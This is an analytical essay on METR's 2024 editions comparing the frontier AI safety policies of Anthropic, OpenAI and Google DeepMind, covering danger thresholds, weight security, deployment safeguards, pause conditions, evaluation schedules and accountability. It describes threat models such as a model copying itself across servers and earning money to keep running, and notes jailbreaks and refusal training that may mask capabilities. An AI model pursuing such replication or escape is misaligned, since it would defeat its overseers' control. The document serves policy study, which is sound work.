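# METR's Late-2024 Update of "Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies"

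## The policies being compared and the first edition of August 2024

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the policies in which AI developers set out how they will handle severe risks from their models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has issued four known editions, dated August 2024, November 2024, March 2025 and December 2025. The first two cover three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), and the later two cover twelve.

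### What a frontier safety policy is

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published protocol for testing its most capable models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. The developer names in advance an ability that would make a model dangerous and the protections it would need to keep or release such a model safely. It promises to test for the ability and to stop if the ability appears before the protections are ready. In the March 2025 edition, METR describes the aim as keeping risk at an "acceptable level" and adds in a footnote that there is no consensus on what that level is.

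METR, then called ARC Evals, publicly set out the idea of a "responsible scaling policy" (RSP) on 26 September 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as specifying what level of AI capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up until those protections improve.

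In one of METR's examples, a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols for a biological weapon. Its developer would need restrictions, monitoring or refusal training reliable enough that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help. It would also need security strong enough to prevent theft of the model's weights (its learned numbers), because a thief could run the model without the safeguards. A developer that lacked the safeguards on use would have to withhold the model even from its own staff. If its security were inadequate, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and build no further models of that kind until its security was strong enough. All three policies that METR later compared distinguish the danger of letting people use a model from the danger of merely possessing it.

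METR expected voluntary commitments such as these policies to fall short, and wrote that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It edited this passage a month later because some readers had worried that METR would seem to be saying the opposite. It hoped that the policies would give companies and governments practice for binding rules, and that third parties would compare, criticise and stress-test the policies.

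In the March 2025 edition, METR writes that it introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic's policy supports this claim, even though it took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. Anthropic (2023) describes its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanks ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". METR had therefore helped with one of the policies it went on to compare, so it was not quite the kind of third party it had in mind in its 2023 post. The idea spread quickly. In October 2023 the UK government described much the same practice in a paper on emerging safety processes: companies would specify risk thresholds beforehand, commit to mitigations at each one, and be prepared to pause if the mitigations were not in place.

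### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary pledges to publish policies of this kind. The official text is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Besides the three companies in METR's comparison, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories including Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere, as well as G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Middle East, and Naver, Samsung and Zhipu.ai from Asia.

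METR quotes four of the commitments at the start of its August edition. Signatories will assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the lifecycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They will set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They will explain how they will identify and apply mitigations that keep risks within those thresholds, for instance by changing how a system behaves or by securing unreleased weights. They will also state what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", they will not develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the threshold.

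How much that last promise binds a company depends on where the company sets its thresholds, which the commitments, as METR quotes them, don't specify. Three signatories had already published detailed policies before the summit, and METR presents these as expanding on the high-level aims agreed in Seoul. The August edition mentions a fourth developer, the coding-model company Magic, only in a footnote about its commitment to test frontier coding models for dangerous capabilities and put mitigations in place before deploying them.

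### Three ways of grading danger

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. An ASL is strictly a set of safety measures, though people also use the term for a model that needs them. ASL-1 is for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a system trained only to play chess. ASL-2 is for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be practically useful to an attacker. Anthropic placed its Claude 2 model at this level. ASL-3 is for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a baseline such as search engines and textbooks, or that show low-level autonomous capabilities. Anthropic uses "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars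 in damage, directly caused by a model.

Each level pairs containment measures, which Anthropic needs to store the model's weights, with deployment measures, which it needs before anyone may use the model. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined in 2023 and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model. It also noted that the biosafety analogy is imperfect, because the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, while the higher ASLs would cover systems that nobody had built. METR's August 2024 edition used this version of the policy, which Anthropic replaced that October.

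OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, tracks four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI rates a model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that each model is rated both before safeguards (pre-mitigation) and after them (post-mitigation).

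The CBRN category shows how the scale works:

- At "low", a model is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine.
- At "medium", it gives people who are already experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat.
- At "high", it enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or gives someone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, enough help to create a CBRN threat.
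- At "critical", among other possibilities, it gives anyone at all enough help to create a known threat.

Under the framework, OpenAI can deploy only models with a post-mitigation score of "medium" or below, and can further develop only those at "high" or below. The security of the weights depends on the pre-mitigation rating, which makes sense because a thief would get the model without its safeguards. OpenAI (2025) repeated the development rule in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris summit of February 2025.

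Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). For each risky domain, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause harm, then defines the CCL as the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to do so. The version in the August edition covers autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. A model reaches the first autonomy CCL, for example, if it can acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. It reaches the first research CCL if it could significantly accelerate work at a leading laboratory, such as by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress.

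Google DeepMind plans "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model is approaching a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Each test has a pass mark low enough to leave a safety buffer before the next round of testing. Google DeepMind's protections have separate levels for securing the model weights (0 to 4) and for deployment (0 to 3).

### METR's method and the eight elements

The three policies used different vocabularies and had no common scale, and METR arranged them by topic. For each topic, METR names the shared element, defines it in a sentence or two and explains why it matters, with footnotes to published research. It then quotes the policies one after another, with page numbers, and mostly leaves readers to compare them. It does not score or rank the policies. METR also says in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its separate index of published policies, that listing a policy does not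 amount to endorsing it.

The August edition has eight elements:

1. Covered threat models: the dangerous abilities a developer watches for, and the thresholds at which they call for new mitigations.
2. Model weight security: how well a developer must guard the weights as capabilities grow, against anyone from a disgruntled insider to a nation-state.
3. Model deployment mitigations: safeguards on a model in use, such as refusal training, output monitoring and red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards.
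4. Conditions for halting development and deployment: when a developer will stop because a dangerous ability has arrived before the protections for it.
5. Full capability elicitation during evaluations: testing hard enough, with fine-tuning and tools where they help, to bring out what a model can really do. A model that refuses a harmful request may still have the ability.
6. Timing and frequency of evaluations: testing before deployment, during training and afterwards.
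7. Accountability: checks on whether the company keeps its word, such as outside audits or published results.
8. Updating policies over time: how a developer will revise the document as it learns more.

These headings closely resemble METR's own earlier work. In 2023 it had proposed five components for a good RSP: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The 2024 headings split "protections" into weight security and deployment mitigations, for instance, and "evaluation" into the two elements on testing. The overlap that METR found in 2024 is therefore partly to be expected, because the companies were working from similar ideas and at least one had taken METR's advice. This makes it weaker evidence that the three developers had reached the same conclusions independently.

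Policies grouped under a shared heading can also vary a good deal. METR lists four common threat models: biological weapons, cyberoffence, autonomous replication and automated AI research. Yet it quotes Anthropic's policy only under biological weapons and autonomous replication. The list's wording allows this because METR also counts examples of evaluations that a company gives in a model card (the fact sheet published with a model), not just those in its policy.

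METR writes that all three frameworks "require" evaluations at regular intervals and after significant increases in effective compute, a measure of training scale that counts better algorithms as well as more computation. The excerpts quoted below this claim are less strict. OpenAI promises to test as often as needed, including whenever effective compute more than doubles, but gives no calendar interval. Google DeepMind is only "aiming" to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. Testing at every sixfold increase also happens much less often than testing at every doubling.

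### An example: rules for deployment

The third element illustrates the uses and limits of comparing policies this way. The example applies to both 2024 editions because METR reprinted the OpenAI and Google DeepMind passages on deployment unchanged in November.

OpenAI's passage sets a fixed rule for models with a pre-mitigation rating of "high", such as one that could help someone who has taken one introductory biology course to create a CBRN threat. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until mitigations bring the post-mitigation rating down to "medium". The rule applies even if OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach "high". Possible mitigations include training the model to refuse, removing material from its training data, and restricting deployment to trusted parties. The last option means that a model rated "high" before mitigation could still be available to some users.

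Google DeepMind's passage describes four levels of increasingly strong safeguards. Level 0 is the status quo, with safety fine-tuning and filters against general misuse. At level 1, the company applies prevailing industry safeguards to the specific dangerous capability, "where appropriate", and checks them periodically by red-teaming. At level 2, it also draws up a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in its setting, and uses it to set a target for how robust the safeguards must be. It deploys the model only after showing that they meet the target. Level 3 requires high confidence that nobody can access the capability, and Google DeepMind says how to achieve this is an open research problem.

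Both companies make release depend on how dangerous the model is, and both expect to rely mainly on safeguards. Neither passage gives outsiders a role in deciding whether the safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies differ most in how firmly they commit the company, and on wording alone OpenAI's is stricter. OpenAI says that "only" models at or below a stated rating can be deployed. Google DeepMind describes measures that "may" apply, calls them illustrative, and does not say in the passage which CCL calls for which level of measures. Elsewhere in its framework, it promises not to deploy models with CCLs without "appropriate" deployment mitigations, but the company decides what is appropriate.

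The two policies are harder to rank on the evidence they require. Google DeepMind's level 2 requires setting a target beforehand and showing that the safeguards meet it, whereas OpenAI's passage does not explain what would show that a model had come down from "high" to "medium". OpenAI may release a model rated "medium" for CBRN, even though such a model gives existing experts meaningfully better help with a known threat. OpenAI's ratings also describe the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, while Google DeepMind's levels describe the safeguards themselves. These passages provide no way to convert a "medium" into a deployment level, and METR does not attempt it.

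## The November 2024 revision: its date, its scope and its account of dangerous capabilities

METR revised its comparison of the three policies in November 2024. It first published the document's web page on 29 August and later added a note there recording the November update. The cover of the revised PDF is also dated November 2024. METR does not give the day, and no edition dated December 2024 is known.

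### Dating and citing the revision

METR must have finished the update after 24 October 2024, the date of the latest work it cites, a White House memorandum. It may have finished before 22 November, when it published RE-Bench, its own test comparing AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks. METR does not cite RE-Bench, which would have suited the passage on automated AI research, where it mentions a comparable test by OpenAI. This is only weak evidence, because METR may just have wanted to keep the update short. Similarly, METR cites the September system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for o1, not the new one that OpenAI (2024) issued on 5 December.

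The December date may come from confusion with a later edition, though this is an inference. METR's list of updates includes a "December 2025 Update" of the document, posted on 9 December 2025, but nothing from December 2024. The list is poor evidence that no other edition existed, since it also omits the August 2024 original. METR's *Sitemap* of its 2024 newsletter posts has only one entry for *Common Elements*, so METR seems to have revised the document without announcing it in a new post.

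This means that a citation of the document doesn't reliably show which text someone read. The ready-made citation on METR's page is still dated August 2024, even though the page now leads to the revised text. Anyone who reads the November edition and copies the citation will give the wrong month. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) cites only "METR, 2024" and links to a PDF address with no date in it. In the March 2025 edition, METR describes that edition as building on its work of August 2024 and does not mention November in that passage.

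A quotation from the document may show which version an author used. Any passage about Anthropic's "Required Safeguards" must come from the November 2024 revision, because Anthropic introduced that term in October 2024.

### Still three companies

The November edition covers the same three companies as the August one, under the same eight headings. Magic's policy still appears only in a footnote. METR shortened the footnote without giving a reason, keeping the commitment to evaluate models before deploying them but dropping the words "and enacting mitigations". Anyone relying on the footnote would therefore see a commitment to test models but none to act on the results.

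Four documents that METR cites in November had appeared since the first edition:

- OpenAI's system card for o1-preview and o1-mini, dated 12 September 2024.
- MLE-bench, an open-source OpenAI test of how well models do AI research and development, dated 10 October.
- Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 15 October.
- The US National Security Memorandum on AI of 24 October, which instructed the US AI Safety Institute to test models for several capabilities relevant to national security.

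Anthropic was the only one of the three companies with a new policy. METR quoted the same OpenAI and Google DeepMind documents as before, so most of the changes to the policy excerpts are in Anthropic's.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) separates "Capability Thresholds", which determine when the company must strengthen its protections, from "Required Safeguards", which specify those protections. Under the 2023 policy, a model that met any of the criteria for ASL-3 needed all the ASL-3 protections, whereas a threshold in the new policy can require stronger security, stronger controls on use, or both. The new policy also uses "ASL" only for safeguards, no longer for models. METR made a matching change in its introduction to the threat models, replacing "dangerous capability levels" with "dangerous capability thresholds".

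### Biological weapons

In August, METR wrote that language models could give detailed advice relevant to creating a biological weapon but offered no "substantially improved assistance compared to access to a search engine". In November, METR repeated the statement about detailed advice but removed the comparison with a search engine. It added that OpenAI had found that o1-preview and o1-mini reached its "medium" risk threshold because they could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats.

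METR summarises how OpenAI tested the models. Biology experts helped design questions about biological risk. OpenAI then compared the models' long answers with experts' answers for accuracy, assessed how helpful experts found the models, and measured how well the models could automate laboratory work. It also ran LAB-Bench, an open-source biology benchmark. The November edition is more useful here than the first, which gave no comparable description of how a company had reached a rating.

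The deletion doesn't mean that METR now thought models gave everyone more help than a search engine. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* quotes OpenAI as saying that non-experts could not use the models to create biological threats. METR's August statement could therefore still have been true of beginners, though it was no longer safe to apply it to all users. These findings are about models from 2024, and the o1 ratings are no guide to the biological or cyber ratings of models in late 2026. Anthropic's policy alone had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

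In August, METR quoted OpenAI's definitions of all four levels of CBRN risk. In November, it quoted only "high" and "critical", even though it reported for the first time that a model had reached "medium". The November edition includes another excerpt allowing OpenAI to deploy a model whose post-mitigation score is "medium", but no description of what such a model can do. The omitted definition depends on whether a model gives experts "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase that Pistillo notes observers could reasonably interpret differently.

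The excerpt from Anthropic's policy became more specific. The 2023 policy, as METR quoted it in August, triggered ASL-3 when a model substantially increased the risk of deliberately caused catastrophe, and Anthropic was still developing its tests for biological weapons. The new threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. A model that reaches it needs both the ASL-3 security and deployment measures.

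In an appendix that METR does not quote, Anthropic explains how it measures this help. It compares what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. The 2023 policy had used "today's" resources as the baseline. Fixing the year prevents the baseline from rising as AI tools spread, which could otherwise make each new model seem to add little. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is hard to make. It plans to share its list of specific worrying capabilities with bodies such as AI safety institutes but otherwise keeps the list confidential, so other outsiders can't check exactly where the threshold lies.

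With this change, all three companies had a threshold for helping people without specialist knowledge. OpenAI's "high" level and a separate Google DeepMind CCL covered helping experts develop novel threats, whereas Anthropic's threshold covered only people with basic technical backgrounds.

### Cyberattacks

In August, METR quoted only OpenAI and Google DeepMind on cyberattacks. In November, it added an Anthropic excerpt describing "Cyber Operations" as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Examples include discovering new chains of zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) and breaking into networks on a large scale undetected.

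The excerpt comes from a table in Anthropic's policy, separate from its capability thresholds, that lists capabilities needing "significant investigation" and possibly stronger safeguards than ASL-2. Readers could easily mistake it for a threshold because METR places it beside OpenAI's "high" and "critical" levels and Google DeepMind's CCLs, but Anthropic had not set one. Anthropic says the exact threshold and safeguards are "not clear at present" and promises ongoing assessments, with the aim of setting a threshold in a later version. It adds that stronger safeguards may prove unnecessary, for instance because defenders can use the same abilities.

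METR left out this introduction. The excerpt still contains hints of a weaker commitment, under which Anthropic will consult experts, consider restricting access, and test either before or after deployment. Testing after deployment could not by itself prevent the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) lists only two thresholds, for CBRN weapons and AI research.

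Anthropic's position on cyberattacks may have become less binding. The 2023 trigger covered any model that substantially increased the risk of deliberately caused catastrophe, which could have included a catastrophic cyberattack. But Anthropic had not yet developed tests for that, so it is hard to know whether the old wording would have made a difference.

METR's description of the danger hardly changed. In both editions, it wrote that models had an "emerging ability" to solve cybersecurity challenges and exploit weaknesses in websites and open-source software. In November, it added two more sets of open-source tests, eyeballvul and a collection from Google DeepMind, and noted that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published results from testing their own models.

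### Automated AI research

The August version's passage on automated AI research did not quote Anthropic. The November revision quotes Anthropic's new policy, which sets a threshold for this capability. A model reaches the threshold if it can do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely, or if it causes a "dramatic acceleration" in the rate of effective scaling, meaning growth in effective compute.

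Anthropic defines that acceleration in the appendix. It would count if, in a single year, the effective compute used to train the world's most capable model grew by as much as it did in an average two years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimates the average yearly growth by multiplying three factors:

- 4.2 for growth in the computing power used in training;
- 2.8 for more efficient algorithms;
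- 3 for improvements made after training, such as better prompting.

The product is about 35, so two years' progress is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000 times. Anthropic describes the third factor as an informal estimate, and squaring the product magnifies any error in it. If that factor were actually 2, two years' progress would be only about 550 times.

A model that crosses this threshold needs at least ASL-3 security. Anthropic expects to require more, including protection against theft by states and a strong argument about the risk that the model is pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The threshold does not automatically require the ASL-3 deployment measures, presumably because Anthropic is concerned here with how quickly AI might advance rather than with what customers might do with the model.

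Anthropic's figure, which amounts to doubling the pace, measures something different from the tripling in Google DeepMind's first research CCL, so it is not necessarily a lower bar. Anthropic counts growth in computing power and improvements made after training as well as progress in algorithms. OpenAI gives another kind of example for "critical", a model that could independently find and confirm a way to double the efficiency of computation.

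METR supports its discussion with two sources published since the August edition. MLE-bench is a public test of some of the relevant skills. The National Security Memorandum required a government institute to test for the ability to automate the development of other dangerous models. METR had previously relied mainly on research papers and the companies' own policies to describe this danger.

### Autonomous replication

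In autonomous replication, a model copies itself across servers, manages its own operation and earns money to keep running. In August, METR quoted Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model would need ASL-3 protections if it succeeded on at least 50% of a listed set of tasks. In November, METR quoted Anthropic's explanation that Anthropic had replaced this fixed trigger with a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint leads to further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards, but does not automatically raise the protections.

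Anthropic defines the checkpoint as the ability to carry out a wide range of software engineering tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. It regards this ability as an early sign of both automated AI research and autonomous replication. By the time a model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic "aims" to have met the ASL-3 security standard or to be close to it. It says it will then also define the safeguards for automated research in more detail and test fully for that threshold.

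A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that Anthropic had replaced a worrying capability with a much more dangerous one, automated AI research, without explaining why, and that the checkpoint did not commit Anthropic to any particular action. The second objection is overstated, because Anthropic does promise more testing and more detailed requirements. The first is stronger. Anthropic writes that it no longer believes the original level of ability would require ASL-3, but the changelog passage that METR quotes contains no evidence for this.

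Another reader corrected the commenter on two other points. The 2023 policy had not fully specified its evaluations either, and the new one did not let the chief executive simply declare a model safe. The commenter withdrew both claims but still thought a 50% success rate was a more objective trigger than a judgement made inside the company. That seems right as far as replication is concerned, because others can see the required pass rate even if it is badly chosen.

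METR also improved its treatment of OpenAI's policy on autonomous replication. In August, it had illustrated the topic with OpenAI's "low" and "medium" autonomy levels, neither of which mentions a model copying itself. The "critical" level does describe a model that can "survive and replicate in the wild", but METR had quoted it under AI research. In November, METR split the definition of "critical" between the two topics. This made the contrast with Anthropic clearer, since OpenAI rules out further development while the post-mitigation risk remains "critical", whereas Anthropic's checkpoint calls for more evaluation and preparation.

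METR did not revise its summary to reflect Anthropic's change. In both editions, it writes that each framework "describes" threat models including autonomous replication. This is still loosely true, because Anthropic discusses models that could earn money and run copies of themselves. In its conclusion, METR makes the stronger claim that each framework involves evaluations for autonomous replication. This is only indirectly true of Anthropic, since the checkpoint tests software engineering as a possible precursor.

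The mismatch is greatest with METR's own definition of this element, which is about thresholds that "require new mitigations". Anthropic's excerpts covered two threat models in August and all four in November, but only those on biological weapons and automated AI research met that definition.

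## What the November 2024 revision changed on safeguards, pauses, testing and oversight

In the seven elements after the threat models, too, nearly all the changes come from Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which Anthropic announced as a "more flexible and nuanced approach" to risk. METR changed only one other excerpt, lengthening its quotation from OpenAI on accountability. (Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026.)

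For weight security and deployment, METR also switched from quoting a summary table in Anthropic's policy in August to quoting the detailed requirements in November. Some rules that look new in November were already in the 2023 policy.

### Security of the model weights

In August, METR briefly quoted Anthropic's security aims. Anthropic would protect the weights of its models at the time against opportunistic attackers. At ASL-3, it would make theft by non-state attackers unlikely and theft by states expensive.

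In November, METR quoted the new ASL-3 Security Standard, under which Anthropic must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal the weights. These attackers include criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic must meet four criteria:

- Threat modelling: it works out how attackers might reach the weights and plans how to keep that analysis up to date.
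- Security frameworks: it follows industry standards and extends them where necessary.
- Audits: it plans audits of its security and reports the findings to management. It expects these to include independent checks and tests by expert red-teamers.
- Third-party environments: it documents how a model meets the other criteria when it runs on a partner's systems.

METR's excerpt leaves out the attackers that the standard does not cover, which are state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also excluded the non-state groups but promised that states could not steal the weights "without significant expense". The newer policy therefore commits Anthropic to less against a state determined to break in. Anthropic's reason is that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase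 such attackers' ability to do harm. This does not address what might happen if a state passed the weights to someone else.

The November edition also no longer describes the ASL-2 measures, even though they applied to all of Anthropic's models at the time. It doesn't mention that Anthropic's ASL-2 security standard no longer included a commitment to protect against distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Anthropic said it dropped the commitment because its ASL-2 models had not yet reached potentially harmful thresholds.

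METR's links beside the excerpts on weight security and test timing still use the address it gave in August for the 2023 policy, so its quotations are best checked by opening the October 2024 policy directly.

### Safeguards on models in use

The August excerpt listed measures Anthropic would put in place at ASL-3, including automated detection of misuse, controls on internal use and maximum response times for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Experts would also red-team each way of using the model, such as fine-tuning.

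Under the November excerpt, Anthropic must show that its safeguards are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. It has to meet seven criteria:

1. Map the ways in which someone could misuse the system catastrophically.
2. Build several layers of defence, so that one layer can catch what another misses.
3. Show by red-teaming that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently.
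4. Find and fix breaches quickly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in an attacker's ability to cause catastrophe.
5. State in advance what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable, and review the system against it.
6. Decide when trusted users may have a version with fewer safeguards, and show that other controls make up the difference.
7. Document how the model meets these criteria on a partner's platform.

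This promise is more demanding than a list of measures. A detection system that missed most attacks would still count as automated detection, but it would be hard to reconcile with the third criterion. The approach also brings Anthropic closer to Google DeepMind's level 2, which relies on a safety case. Anthropic says safety cases inspired its new assessment process.

Anthropic's full 2023 policy was less of a checklist than it appears in METR's August excerpt. It already required that red-teamers try, but fail, to get information that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse. Anthropic expected them to spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic. It also promised to keep users' prompts and the model's responses for at least 30 days.

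The 2024 policy has neither figure. Anthropic will keep logs where necessary, and it does not specify the hours or pass mark for red-teaming. In its changelog, Anthropic says it made the requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" so that it could adapt as its understanding improved. This leaves outsiders with fewer specific promises to check. Alongside the new policy, Anthropic published more concrete plans, including classifiers that would screen questions and answers in real time, but described them as non-binding.

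### Halting development and deployment

In August, METR quoted Anthropic's general commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures, and to manage its plans and finances to support a pause.

The November excerpt covers cases where a model needs ASL-3 safeguards but Anthropic cannot put them in place immediately. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, may first approve interim measures. These must give the same assurance as the ASL-3 standard but can be faster or simpler to implement. For example, Anthropic might block some of the model's answers or move the model's weights to an isolated network. The two executives share their plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to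 the policy.

If interim measures can't reduce the risk enough, Anthropic will withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. If the problem is security, it will delete the weights. Until it meets the ASL-3 Security Standard, it will also pause training of any other model at least as capable.

Anthropic may have made its promise more specific. The August excerpt does not cover what would happen to an existing model, whereas the new one commits Anthropic to withdrawing the model or deleting its weights if other measures fail. Under the 2023 policy, executives would only have met to decide whether the danger merited deletion.

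The other reading is that Anthropic made the promise easier to keep without a pause. Interim measures come first, approved by the company's own executives, and Anthropic says stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary". Anthropic also dropped its promise to prepare its finances for a pause, and now says only that it will "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses.

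The 2023 policy gives this second reading some support, because it contained a detailed procedure that METR did not quote. If a model crossed a test threshold before the containment measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse the risk. If the model really was close to the next level, training would not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. Anthropic had designed the tests to trigger before a model became dangerous.

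In the 2024 policy, the restrictions apply once Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer determine that a model requires ASL-3 safeguards. They must treat the model as having crossed the threshold if they cannot show that it is far enough below it. A pause therefore depends more on executives' judgement and less on a test result. But once the restriction on training applies, the policy as worded lifts it only when Anthropic meets the full security standard, not when it adopts interim measures.

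In a conclusion added to the November edition, METR writes that the frameworks "commit to halting development and/or deployment" if mitigations fall short of predefined standards. This fits OpenAI's limits on post-mitigation risk better than Google DeepMind's wording, under which the company would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early warning tests.

### How often the companies test

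Anthropic's 2023 rule, as METR quoted it in August, required testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. The three-month tests were meant to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

Under the new rule, Anthropic does a preliminary assessment of whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that was fully tested. A model qualifies if its effective compute has grown fourfold or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation have built up. The Responsible Scaling Officer can also call for full testing at any time. Otherwise the model needs no further tests.

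Anthropic says the three-month interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It had finished its most recent round three days late and found that the extra time improved the results. Three extra days are weak evidence for doubling the interval, although the general worry about rushed tests is reasonable.

To see how the rules work in practice, suppose the effective compute of a developer's models grows eightfold over a year at a steady rate. It doubles every four months, reaching four times its starting level after eight months and six times after a little more than ten. Suppose also that the developer improves its fine-tuning throughout the year and last ran full tests just before the year began.

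| Rule | Tests due because of compute | Tests due because of time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: every 4x and every 3 months | Month 8 | Months 3, 6, 9 and 12 |
| Anthropic, October 2024: 4x or 6 months | None | Months 6 and 12 |
| OpenAI: more than 2x | About months 4, 8 and 12 | None |
| Google DeepMind: aims for every 6x and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | About month 10 | Months 3, 6, 9 and 12 |

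Anthropic goes from four or five rounds of full testing to two, the fewest of the three companies. Its fourfold trigger has no effect in this example because effective compute has grown only about 2.8 times by month 6, when testing resets the baseline. The compute trigger would come first only if effective compute grew more than 16 times a year, which is fourfold every six months.

Growth has probably been slower than that on average. Anthropic's estimates for 2018 to 2024 imply about 12-fold growth a year, excluding improvements made after training. At that pace, the six-month limit would still usually determine when Anthropic tested.

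The number of tests is only a rough guide to how strict the companies are. OpenAI also promises to test after a major algorithmic breakthrough, and a careful test twice a year could reveal more than a hurried one every quarter. The companies may also measure effective compute differently, and Anthropic calls measuring it "an open research question".

In November, METR repeated its claim that all three frameworks require tests at regular intervals, although OpenAI's sets no interval. If a developer kept effective compute constant for a year and only improved its fine-tuning, Anthropic's new rule would require two full tests, while OpenAI's rule of testing at each doubling of effective compute would require none. OpenAI would still be bound by its promise to test as often as needed, but it would have to suspect a change before it knew a test was due.

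### How hard they test

Anthropic's elicitation excerpt changed from describing good practice to stating what the company must demonstrate. In August, METR quoted Anthropic as saying that nobody could establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, so the company would test with techniques close to its best and make sure that a model's training to refuse harmful requests did not hide what it could do. Anthropic would also fine-tune and test models partway through training.

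The new standard requires Anthropic to show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's "cannot elicit sufficiently useful results" from the model. Anthropic assumes that attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, so it tests versions without safety training. At a minimum, it fine-tunes these versions to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

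This puts the burden of proof on Anthropic, but the company removed two numbers that were in its 2023 policy. That policy counted abilities that someone could bring out by spending up to 1% of the model's training cost. It also aimed for a safety buffer of six times the effective compute between the point where a test triggered and the danger level. Anthropic now makes informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next tests, because it considers the science too immature to set a precise buffer.

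METR does not mention how well Anthropic had followed its old rules. Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model work through a problem step by step. It also had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. They show that a company can miss parts of a detailed testing commitment it has published, and comparing policies alone would not reveal this.

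### Accountability

METR's August excerpt from Anthropic on accountability was a single sentence recommending external audits for a future ASL-4 laboratory. In November, METR quoted ten commitments instead. Six concern internal governance:

- keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer;
- practising for emergencies;
- sharing summaries of test reports with staff;
- asking internal teams to review those reports;
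- letting staff report breaches of the policy anonymously;
- not using non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns.

Anthropic will publish summaries of its assessments, consult external experts, and notify the US government if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection. About once a year, it will also commission a third party to review whether it has followed the policy's main procedures.

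The external review is the most important addition, because Anthropic had previously suggested outside audits only for ASL-4. But the reviewers will check "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so they could confirm that Anthropic had written a required report without judging whether its conclusion was right.

Some of the internal commitments were older than METR's comparison suggests. Anthropic's 2023 policy already provided for testing emergency procedures and for a Responsible Scaling Officer who reported to the board every quarter. It also promised a way to report breaches anonymously by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3.

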